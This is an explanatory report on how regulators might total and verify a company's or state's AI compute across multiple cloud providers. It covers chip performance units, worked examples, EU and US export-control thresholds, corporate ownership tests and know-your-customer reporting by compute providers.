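# Verifying an Actor's Total AI Compute and Capabilities Across Many Cloud Providers

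## What a total of AI compute is and why no single provider can see it

Compute is the processing power used to train an AI model and run it for users. For the most advanced models, nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Data centers hold thousands of these chips. The *actor* is the company, corporate group or state whose total compute a regulator wants to know. A *provider* is a firm that rents out access to AI chips, whether or not it owns the building they are in. An actor can own some chips, rent others from several providers, and spread both across buildings that belong to other firms. Verifying its total compute means working out the total from the outside and checking whether it matches what the actor has said.

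Governments want such totals because they have started to base rules on amounts of compute. The United States limits exports of advanced chips. Since November 2026, it has also required a license for chips bound for data centers that rent more than a set amount of capacity to certain companies, including those with Chinese parents, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). International caps are still hypothetical, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two governments that distrust each other might check a limit on large training runs, starting with locating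 the chips. Under any of these rules, an actor over the limit can appear to comply if the total omits even one provider.

### The parties and what each can see

Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell their chips through several channels. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe Nvidia's in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some end customers buy from Nvidia directly, while others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which build the chips into complete computers. Others buy through distributors, of which only a few are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors rarely deal with end customers and instead sell through resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and scattered around the world. The designer's sales records therefore identify a chip's first buyer much more reliably than its final one. Avellar and Grunewald judge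 that following every chip's full paper trail through this network is not feasible.

Different parties may own a data center's building, guard it, own its chips and use its compute, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports. The US Commerce Department had to allow for such arrangements when it rewrote its rules for trusted data centers in January 2025 (it has since withdrawn those rules). A colocation landlord rents out space, power and cooling to a tenant who brings its own chips. A cloud provider rents out time on the chips, and its customer may never enter the building or own anything in it. Lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips. A second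 kind of reseller rents capacity wholesale from a cloud provider and rents it out to its own customers.

At the end of the chain stands the AI developer, which trains models, or serves them to users, or both.

| Party | What its records show of an actor's compute | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips it sold to the actor directly | Chips that reached the actor through others; everything the actor rents |
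| Server maker | Servers it sold to the actor | Other makers' servers; later resale; rentals |
| Distributor | Shipments to resellers | Usually the end customer |
| Hardware reseller | Its own customers' orders | What those customers buy elsewhere or sell on |
| Colocation landlord | The tenant's name, floor space and power draw | Often which chips stand in the racks, and who uses them remotely |
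| Cloud provider | Chips rented to the actor, hours of use, power and network traffic | The actor's code and data; its own chips; its rentals elsewhere |
| Capacity reseller | What its own customers rent | The same customers' dealings with other firms |
| AI developer | All of its own use, owned and rented | Little, but it may have reason to understate |

The cloud provider has a fuller view of a customer's compute use than any other outside party. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers. Every provider keeps customer names, addresses and payment details, though a customer can falsify many of these. Every provider also records which hardware a customer rented and for how many hours, because it uses these records for billing. Heim and colleagues rate them as very hard or impossible for the customer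 to alter. Providers monitor power use and traffic between machines for maintenance, and some record how hard each chip is working. They do not normally inspect the customer's code or data, and they design their systems so that they cannot.

None of this extends past the provider's own machines. A provider can fairly easily add up the work a developer spreads over several of its data centers, but if the developer uses several providers, only the developer has the records needed to calculate the total. Heim and colleagues note that developers' own reports may become less reliable as developers gain more incentive to obscure the figures. They also include companies that run their models in their own data centers, since a developer could otherwise escape any count of rented compute by calling its use internal.

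### Three totals and the units for them

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, typically a multiplication or an addition. A total of FLOP measures work done, while the easily confused FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures capacity. The difference is roughly that between the distance a truck has driven and its top speed.

AI chips do most of their work in a paired step: they multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. By convention, as WikiChip explains, that step counts as two operations. US export controls build on the same step. Their measure of a single chip, total processing performance or TPP, is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps (in trillions per second) times the bit length of the numbers, as the National Law Review (2026) sets out. Put more simply:

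TPP = peak speed in trillions of FLOP/s × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, and TPP offsets this by multiplying speed by bit length. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing that by 16 bits gives a peak speed of 989.5 trillion FLOP/s. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

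With these units one can ask about three different totals.

- **Chips owned.** This is a matter of property, and sales records and inventories bear on it. The unit is a count of chips or their aggregate TPP.
- **Capacity accessible now.** This adds what the actor rents to what it owns and can use itself, in aggregate TPP or FLOP/s. It can change overnight when a rental contract starts or ends.
- **Operations performed over a period.** This is the work the chips have done for the actor, in FLOP, and it only grows.

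The choice among them depends on the rule. Avellar and Grunewald match operations to thresholds for training runs, and capacity to caps on how much a provider may supply. The link between capacity and operations is a formula that they and Heim and colleagues both use in some version:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach while the actor has them. It is the hardest of the four terms to learn from outside. The bill shows the type and number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed.

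### One actor, five providers

Suppose an actor owns no AI chips at all. It rents 600 H100s from each of five providers that have no connection with one another, keeps them for 100 days (8,640,000 seconds) and runs them at 40% utilization. For one provider the capacity is

600 × 15,832 = 9,499,200 TPP

and the operations come to

600 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP

| | Each provider's view | The actor's total |
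|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by the actor | 0 | 0 |
| Chips rented | 600 | 3,000 |
| Aggregate TPP | about 9.5 million | about 47.5 million |
| Chip-hours billed | 1.44 million | 7.2 million |
| Operations in 100 days | about 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP | about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP |

A regulator who counted only the chips this actor owns would find none, and one who asked a single provider would get an accurate answer covering only a fifth of the total. The actor's compute at each provider is below 12 million TPP, where the US rule of November 2026 begins to apply, but it has access to almost four times that amount overall. Its total operations are also slightly above 10^25. This does not show that the actor trained a model past the EU threshold, because that threshold applies to each model separately. As Heim and colleagues note, a customer's total is an upper bound on any single workload within it.

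The actor can also spread its work over time. If it rents 600 chips from the first provider for 100 days, then 600 from the second, and so on, it never has more than 9.5 million TPP, yet after 500 days it has performed the same 1.03 × 10^25 operations. A running count of operations would detect this, but a cap on capacity would not. If the actor instead rents 3,000 chips from each provider in turn for 20 days, each provider records only 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP, but also records a customer with 47.5 million TPP. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both quantities for this reason. If the actor rents from all five providers at once, both figures stay low at each one, and only adding the figures across providers reveals the total.

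The five sites can serve a finished model without being linked, because each can run its own copy. Training one model across them is harder because the chips must keep exchanging results. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training large systems required chips in one place. That same year, Scher and Thiergart expected advances in distributed training to let many data centers act effectively as one, and gave this as a reason to track chips rather than look for large buildings.

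Heim and colleagues also argued that splitting work across providers is less of a concern because few providers can supply compute at the largest scale. If lawmakers set a threshold slightly above the compute used for today's biggest models, the next generation will need roughly ten times that amount, so a developer would have to find more than ten such providers to stay below the threshold at each. This argument is persuasive for the threshold they had in mind, 10^26 operations, but much weaker for one of 12 million TPP, which the National Law Review translates into 758 H100s. Data centers for advanced AI hold tens of thousands of chips, so an order for 600 would hardly stand out.

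### Why the sums go wrong

The arithmetic above assumed that the regulator had accurate inputs. Each input can be wrong, and some of the errors are large compared with the margins that matter.

Peak speed is an upper limit, which Netlib's slide *Theoretical Peak Performance* describes as the speed a vendor "is guaranteed never to exceed". Chips run below it while waiting for data, other chips or repairs, and a customer may leave rented chips idle. The example's total passed 10^25 FLOP only because it assumed 40% utilization. At 34%, the figure Heim and colleagues use in their own estimate, the same 3,000 chips perform about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 50% about 1.28 × 10^25. A provider can narrow this range if it can read the counters inside its chips. Otherwise, it may estimate utilization from power consumption, which does not rise in proportion to the work done, or apply a default assumption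 to the hours billed.

Even a chip's published peak speed leaves room for disagreement. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. At the peak speed derived from the chip's TPP, 989.5 trillion FLOP/s, the run would need about 38,000. Their count implies a speed of about 630 trillion FLOP/s, so two regulators using the same formula and utilization could differ by more than half over how many chips a developer would need.

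Different types of chip also can't be totaled by simply counting them. By the National Law Review's figures, the actor's 3,000 H100s have about the same aggregate TPP as 1,320 of Nvidia's later B200 chips or 880 of its B300s. Adding up TPP gives a comparable total for peak capacity, but chips with equal TPP can still differ in memory and connection speed, which affect how much of that peak a given job can use. A total of operations also depends on the bit length of the numbers processed. An H100 has the same TPP for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but it processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so a log of operations would show twice as many FLOP at 8 bits for the same chips and hours.

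Resale can cause the same chip to be counted twice. Suppose the third of the five providers has no chips of its own and rents its 600 from the fourth. The US rule covers access through an intermediary as well as direct access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under a reporting rule drafted the same way, both firms would have reason to list those 600 chips against the actor. Adding the five reports then gives 3,600 chips, or 57 million TPP, a fifth more than the true total. A regulator could instead count only the chips reported by the firm that deals with the final customer. But if the third provider is abroad or fails to report, its 600 chips go uncounted and the total falls to 2,400 chips, or 38 million TPP. The regulator has to know which chips each report refers to in order to get the total right.

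Training compute is harder to total because the hardware often does the same arithmetic more than once. To save memory, training software can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when it needs them. When a machine fails, the run goes back to its last saved state and repeats the work since then. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), the EU guidelines permit estimating training compute either by tracking hardware use or by calculating the operations from the model's architecture. Hardware counters record the repeated work, but a calculation from the architecture can leave it out. In a typical training step, the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which produces the model's output. Calculating the whole forward pass a second time therefore adds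 about a third. If the actor's software did so throughout, and the 40% utilization counted every operation, only about 7.7 × 10^24 of its 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP would be arithmetic that the model's design requires.

### Verification, correctness and completeness

Estimating a total and verifying one are different tasks. An estimate gives the amount of compute an actor probably has, with some margin of error, and an analyst can make one without the actor's cooperation or any claim to test. Verification checks compliance with a rule or the accuracy of a *declaration*, which is a statement by an actor or provider of what it holds, rents, supplies or runs. Avellar and Grunewald define verification of export controls as obtaining information that shows with high confidence whether someone has broken them. Scher and Thiergart's definition is looser and requires only greater confidence that the other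 side is keeping to the agreement.

A rough estimate can be good enough for verification. A regulator that can only place an actor's total between 40 and 60 million TPP still knows that it is past 12 million. A tighter estimate of 11 to 13 million would not show whether the actor is past 12 million. The example's total of operations is similarly close to the line. It exceeds 10^25 by about 3%, so assuming slightly lower utilization would bring it below.

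A declaration is *correct* if what it states is true, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that alleges a failure of correctness. Prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme involved placing non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, where inspectors expected to find the real machines. An inspector who tests the equipment and examines the labels has a fair chance of discovering this kind of deception.

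Incompleteness is harder to find. Suppose the actor with five providers declares only one of its rentals. Inspectors visit that provider, count 600 working H100s, match every serial number and check the bills. Everything in the declaration is correct, but it omits four-fifths of the actor's compute. The site may contain no evidence of the other rentals, in which case inspecting it more carefully would not reveal them.

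In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, concentrated on inspecting particular facilities. Avellar and Grunewald write that this approach contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to draw on a broad range of information about a state as a whole. Avellar and Grunewald argue that inspections of AI chips must likewise be part of a system that looks for evasion as well as confirming what owners have declared.

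## Who counts as one actor under limits on total compute

A regulator cannot tell whether a declaration is complete until it has decided whose compute belongs in it. The five-provider example left out this step by treating the actor as one company with one name. Real companies have subsidiaries, part-owners and customers of their own. The limits that governments and suppliers have set so far differ in which of these they count as part of the company, and several are not tied to a particular actor at all.

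| Limit | What it adds up | Over whom or what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10^25 operations | Operations spent on training | One model |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025: 790 million TPP | Chips going into a country | One country |
| US rule of January 2026: 50% of US volume | Shipments of one chip product | All buyers in China and Macau |
| Nvidia's reported limit: 49% | A data center operator's business | All of the operator's Chinese customers |
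| US rule of November 2026: 12 million TPP | Capacity that customers can use remotely | Companies from restricted countries, at one data center or a linked group |

The EU threshold applies to each model separately, so an actor can stay below it by spreading its operations over enough models, no matter how large its total is. All the operations for a single model count together, regardless of who owns the chips or how many providers the developer rents them from.

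The country limit comes from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The rule would have given many countries an allocation of 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s. Buyers in a country would have shared its allocation, so a company with data centers in three countries could have drawn on three allocations. The rule also had a limit much closer to a single actor, under which a customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, which it had never enforced, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

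The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for licensing exports of certain chips to China and Macau. One condition limits total shipments of a product to those two places to 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If a chip company ships 200,000 units of a product to those American customers, it can ship up to 100,000 to China and Macau combined. The cap rises and falls with American demand, and the ratio doesn't prevent a single Chinese company from taking all 100,000.

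Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, leaving 49% for all Chinese customers together. "Business" could mean revenue or computing power, and the two can differ substantially when customers pay different prices. A percentage also doesn't limit the absolute amount. If the 49% refers to computing power, an operator with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese company.

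### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) comes closest to limiting what a particular company can use. It is an interim final rule, so it became binding on companies on 19 November 2026, before the comment deadline of 19 January 2027.

The rule responds to an offshore chip rental business that grew under the older controls. From October 2023, US rules barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in data centers outside China, according to National Law Review. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips.

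The central clause requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data center if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. Here, "restricted companies" means companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

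Twelve million TPP is a low threshold. It corresponds to 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 chips each. That is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a customer every year. But the threshold limits only capacity, so a customer can stay under it and still accumulate operations over time. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, 750 H100s perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations a year and reach 10^25 in about thirteen months.

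The capacity may be at one data center or spread across "linked" ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities whose physical or digital network lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings and running them as one system.

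The rule still applies after delivery. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even though the machines have not moved. WilmerHale notes that the duty falls on whoever has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Suppliers must also warn recipients of this in advance, according to the National Law Review.

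Suppliers must find out who a data center's customers are by obtaining information on its know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center will not or cannot answer, the supplier must presume that the data center serves restricted companies above the threshold, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. US export law already counts awareness of a high probability as "knowledge", so suppliers could not safely ignore strong hints before, but the presumption also counts a missing answer against the sale.

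This is probably the rule's most useful idea for verification, because without it a regulator would have to prove what a silent customer was hiding. It helps less with false answers. Customers can falsify names and addresses, as Heim and colleagues found, and a supplier that has received plausible documents has little reason to look for a problem that would cost it a sale.

Data centers that were serving restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a license to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and warns that a pending application will not satisfy it. The clause applies to a "significant" volume of compute but does not define "significant". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold, but adds that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the license would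 lift.

The count excludes three kinds of compute. The first is compute that a data center provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. The second is all compute in the United States. Chips in an American data center have not left the country, so National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents them there. The third is compute from chips that a restricted company owns and runs at home, since no data center is providing it with access to them. Even perfect enforcement of the rule would therefore not give BIS any actor's total compute.

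One part of the rule does collect data by corporate group. Advanced chips now need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, these reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use them to keep a running total of shipments to each corporate group, but only for American companies, which concern it least.

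### Whose capacity counts toward the 12 million

Suppose the actor with five providers has its headquarters in China, and the providers are all outside the United States and unconnected to one another. Each stays below 12 million TPP, so none of them needs a license under the new clause. If the actor rented the same 3,000 chips from one operator with five linked sites, the operator would need a license. The rule counts the total that a data center or linked group supplies, but it doesn't require anyone to add up what one customer receives from separate suppliers.

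The actor might connect the five sites itself by training one model across them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the definition of linked data centers depends on how the facilities work together and does not require a common owner. BIS could argue that a shared training run links them. It would have more trouble showing that any of the five providers knew about the shared run, because each can monitor only its own machines.

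The 2023 control, which has no 12 million TPP floor, closes part of this gap if BIS interprets it correctly. BIS now interprets exports "for an entity" to include chips in a data center where a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of total compute. In a data center with 1,000 H100s, the actor's 600 are 60% of the total, so the provider's supplier would have needed a license to ship chips there for the actor's use. In a data center with 10,000, the same 600 are 6%, and neither test applies. A restricted company can therefore avoid both tests by renting small shares of large data centers from as many unconnected providers as will rent to it.

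The sum is also uncertain in the opposite case, where one provider has several restricted customers. If two unconnected Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, each has 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must combine them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation does not resolve this, because it refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes the trigger in the singular, as more than 12 million TPP to a company from a restricted country.

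The plural reading seems safer for an operator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their entire customer base. But this reading groups customers strangely. It would count a Chinese game studio and a Cambodian bank together if they rented from the same data center (Cambodia is under a US arms embargo), but it would count a single company renting from five data centers as five separate cases. The limit therefore applies to a provider's restricted customers as a group rather than to any one actor.

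The 50% test in the older control raises the same question. If two restricted customers each use 30% of a data center, together they make up 60% of its use, but neither is the primary user. BIS's wording refers to an entity in the singular, which suggests it would not combine their shares. Nvidia's reported limit would combine them if "business" means computing power, because it counts all Chinese customers toward a single 49% share. Nvidia's instruction to its customers may therefore be stricter than the law on this point.

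Even one customer's compute at one operator can be counted in two separate parts. Suppose an operator runs two sites that share nothing and rents the same Chinese company 700 H100s, or 11.1 million TPP, at each. The clause covers access at one data center or across linked ones, so on its wording neither site is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. Operators could do this for legitimate reasons, such as keeping the count manageable, but they could also do it to reduce the count. BIS would then have to decide whether two clusters with the same owner and the same customer are really unlinked. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for industry to comment on.

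### Ownership and control

This assumes the provider knows which of its customers are restricted. A customer's headquarters are the easiest thing to check but also among the easiest to move. A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore, give it a Singaporean address and staff, and have it sign the rental contract. The ultimate-parent test is meant to catch this by following the chain of ownership up to the parent company in China.

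Several owners may share a company without any of them being its parent, and a minority shareholder may still run it. US export controls have another test for shared ownership, known as the Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in September 2025. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. The rule applies the same restrictions to any company in which organizations on that list, or on certain other lists, together hold at least 50%. BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended.

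A test of control depends on who can direct the company, whatever share they own. The usual evidence is voting rights and the power to appoint directors, though loans and exclusive contracts can give similar control. Four imaginary firms, all headquartered in Singapore, show how the tests differ. For the 50% test, all the Chinese owners are assumed to be on the Entity List.

| Singaporean firm | Ultimate parent | 50% ownership | Control |
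|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company owns all of it | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Three unrelated Chinese companies own 20% each | Probably not, since none is its parent | Restricted, at 60% together | Restricted only if they act together |
| One Chinese company owns 40% and appoints most of the board | Unclear | Not restricted | Restricted |
| A Chinese company spun it off and kept no shares | Not restricted | Not restricted | Depends on the ties that remain |

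Two people who apply an ownership percentage test to the same share register will get the same answer, but owners can easily avoid the test by staying just below the threshold, for example with a 49.9% stake under a 50% threshold. A control test is harder to avoid but requires much more information, some of it in private agreements that a data center has no right to see. Checking control for every customer would take a lot of work for a cloud provider with thousands of them. A regulator could reduce that work by applying the percentage test to everyone and the control test only to customers with large amounts of compute.

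Lawyers disagree about which kind of test the November 2026 rule contains. The clause that requires a license names headquarters and ultimate parents. Under the note on due diligence, suppliers should also find out about direct or indirect "ownership or control". Holland & Knight infers that BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing the license requirement as covering entities located in a restricted country, or owned or controlled by individuals or entities there.

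The narrower reading fits the text better. Both the operative clause and BIS's summary define the restricted customer by headquarters and ultimate parent, and the note concerns what a supplier must find out to apply that definition. On this reading, a 10% Chinese shareholder does not make a Singaporean customer restricted. The status of the firm with a 40% owner that appoints most of the board is much less clear, and a supplier that shipped chips to it without asking BIS would take a considerable risk.

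A spun-off subsidiary is harder to deal with than a minority stake. According to National Law Review, BIS says the ownership checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The checks can detect any shares or board seats the former parent kept, but if it sold everything, they will show a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners. That may be accurate, but the new company might still be doing the same work for the same people, in which case what matters is whom it uses the compute for.

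A rule that limited each actor's total compute would have to identify the members of a corporate group, treat them as one customer, and add up their compute wherever it was. The November rule uses the ultimate parent to determine which companies it covers but, as far as the lawyers can tell, not whose compute to combine. Suppose a Chinese parent and its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore each rent 500 H100s from the same data center. Both are restricted companies under the ultimate-parent test, and together they have 15.8 million TPP. It is unsettled whether the operator has to add their compute together, just as it is for two unrelated companies.

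### Compute used for someone else

A restricted company does not need to rent computing power if another firm will do the computing for it. The rule covers this case with the word "for". According to the official explanation, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the license requirement also applies to a data center whose customer is not restricted but trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it.

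A training contract is the simplest of these. If a Japanese firm rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model that a Chinese company has ordered, the chips are being used on the Chinese company's behalf, and their 15.8 million TPP exceed the threshold. But the data center has to know about the order, and a provider that cannot see its customers' code cannot tell from its own systems whom a model is for. It has to ask the customer and trust the answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centers may have to rewrite their contracts with customers, who may in turn have to rewrite contracts with their own customers.

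"Providing" a model is much broader. A French developer might rent 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and serve its model to thousands of businesses, including one Chinese company. If all the developer's capacity counts, that one customer adds 31.7 million TPP to the total and the data center needs a license. If only the capacity that answers the Chinese company's requests counts, the figure may be a few chips, and it changes from minute to minute. The passage gives no method for dividing the capacity. Counting all of it would make the limit very burdensome for AI developers, while counting only a share would require usage records that the developer has but the data center does not.

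Resellers add another layer between the data center and the user. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the US government had wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a special entity list. That reported wish does not establish that Megaspeed broke any rule. Listing a company restricts what it can receive but does not measure total compute, since it does not show how much compute the company has passed on, or to whom. A new company under another name would also start unlisted, until BIS added it.

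The November rule covers indirect access, so it applies to a reseller's customers. Suppose a reseller with no restricted owners rents 1,500 H100s from a data center and rents 300 to each of five Chinese companies. Ownership checks on the reseller find nothing, but the data center still has to ask about the five companies. Each has 4.7 million TPP, so the answer again depends on whether separate restricted customers count together. If they do, the total is 23.7 million, and if they do not, nobody needs a license. If the reseller refuses to name its customers, the data center cannot answer its own supplier, and the presumption of knowledge then applies to the next shipment of chips. This gives data centers a reason to insist on names, though a weaker one if they already have all the chips they need.

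The rule also relies on other governments. The Commerce Department threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia has announced that its data centers will have to disclose chip imports and power use.

### Whether BIS can regulate rentals

BIS has well-established authority over chips that cross a border, but its authority over computing services is disputed, largely because of its own earlier statements. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider sends its customer only the results of calculations, not goods, software or technology.

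BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the agency restrict remote access to technologies such as AI chips. The bill had some bipartisan support but has not become law. WilmerHale reads BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute, and considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

The wording of the rule provides part of an answer. The license is for exporting or transferring hardware, which existing law covers, and the rental matters only as the hardware's intended use. BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them, and it describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is strong when a supplier is about to ship new servers to a data center that it knows rents to restricted companies. It is weaker when the chips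 have been in the same racks for two years and only the rental contract changes. BIS then has to call the new contract a transfer, and a court might not accept that a change of customer alone turns a service into an export.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale sees evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. The rule's origins matter for its many unclear clauses because the agency that has to interpret them did not draft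 them, though this does not settle the legal question.

More contentiously, BIS asserts that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips sent to restricted companies as recipients or end users, and that it always covered data centers where such a company was the main remote user. BIS advises companies that violated the control under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements contestable. National Law Review treats the claim as retroactive and mocks it.

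The wording of the 2023 control gives BIS some support, since chips can be "for" a company without going to it. Operators have the better case on what they could reasonably have known. The control did not mention rentals, the 2009 and 2014 opinions said cloud computing was outside the regulations, and Legal 500 states without qualification that US export controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026. An operator who signed a large Chinese customer in 2024 could have read everything BIS had published on the subject and concluded that the contract was legal.

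The dispute also affects how much a regulator can learn. To total an actor's compute over several years, BIS would need accurate records of past rentals from data centers, many of them abroad. Under its reading of the 2023 control, an operator that hands over such records may be confessing to a violation. Some will disclose anyway in the hope of leniency, but others will have a strong reason to disclose as little as possible. A promise not to penalize rentals from before November 2026, in return for complete records, would probably yield better data than the current invitation.

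### Cost and confidentiality

Law firms that advise operators expect compliance to be burdensome. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the central clause onerous to apply because operators would have to measure aggregate TPP across customers, decide which facilities are linked, check who owns each customer, and find out what customers do for their own customers. Much of this work is new, since rental contracts typically don't record whom the customer is working for. The firm also considers 90 days a short time to obtain a license when the amount of compute that requires one is undefined.

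Some of the cost comes from the way the rule is written. If BIS stated whether separate customers count together, and how to count a model that serves many users, operators could automate most of the calculation using billing records they already keep. Checks on ownership and on customers' customers would be expensive under any wording. These checks burden small providers most, because they have fewer staff to do them and are more likely to have one customer that uses over half their capacity.

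Confidentiality is a more basic problem. A chip supplier has to collect information about the data center's customer checks and be able to provide it to BIS. Depending on how much detail BIS expects, the data center may have to tell its supplier who its customers are, who owns them and how much compute they use. Cloud providers regard this information as sensitive, and the supplier may be selling to their competitors. A customer of the data center's customer has even less reason to agree, since it has no contract with the data center or the supplier and may not want the supplier to know that it is training a model.

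BIS could avoid some of this by having data centers report to it directly, with the supplier receiving only confirmation that a report exists. The supplier would then learn less about its customers' business, and BIS would have reports from several providers in one place. Under the current rule, the information goes up separate supply chains, so the supplier to one of the actor's five providers has no reason to compare its file with those of the other four.

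## Reports from cloud providers and how to combine them

To add up the compute an actor rents, a regulator needs figures from each of the actor's providers and a way to identify the same actor across them. Providers already keep most of these figures. Identifying the actor is harder, and governments have made little progress on it.

### What a provider can report without reading customer data

US law requires banks to identify their customers, find out who owns them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for firms that rent out AI chips. A provider would record a company's name, legal form, registered address, directors and a unique identifier, such as its tax number. It would also record the personal details of each beneficial owner, meaning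 anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would then check these details against government registers. If the customer rents the compute to others, the provider would ask who those users are.

Providers know how many chip-hours they bill (one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour) and how the chips are connected, because customers specify the connections when they order. Training a large model requires fast links among all the chips, while serving a finished model to users does not, so Egan and Heim suggest using chip-hours and network layout together to tell the two apart. Heim and colleagues expect that providers could learn to use power readings and similar data to recognize a large training run and estimate how many operations it used. Providers could not tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular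 safety test.

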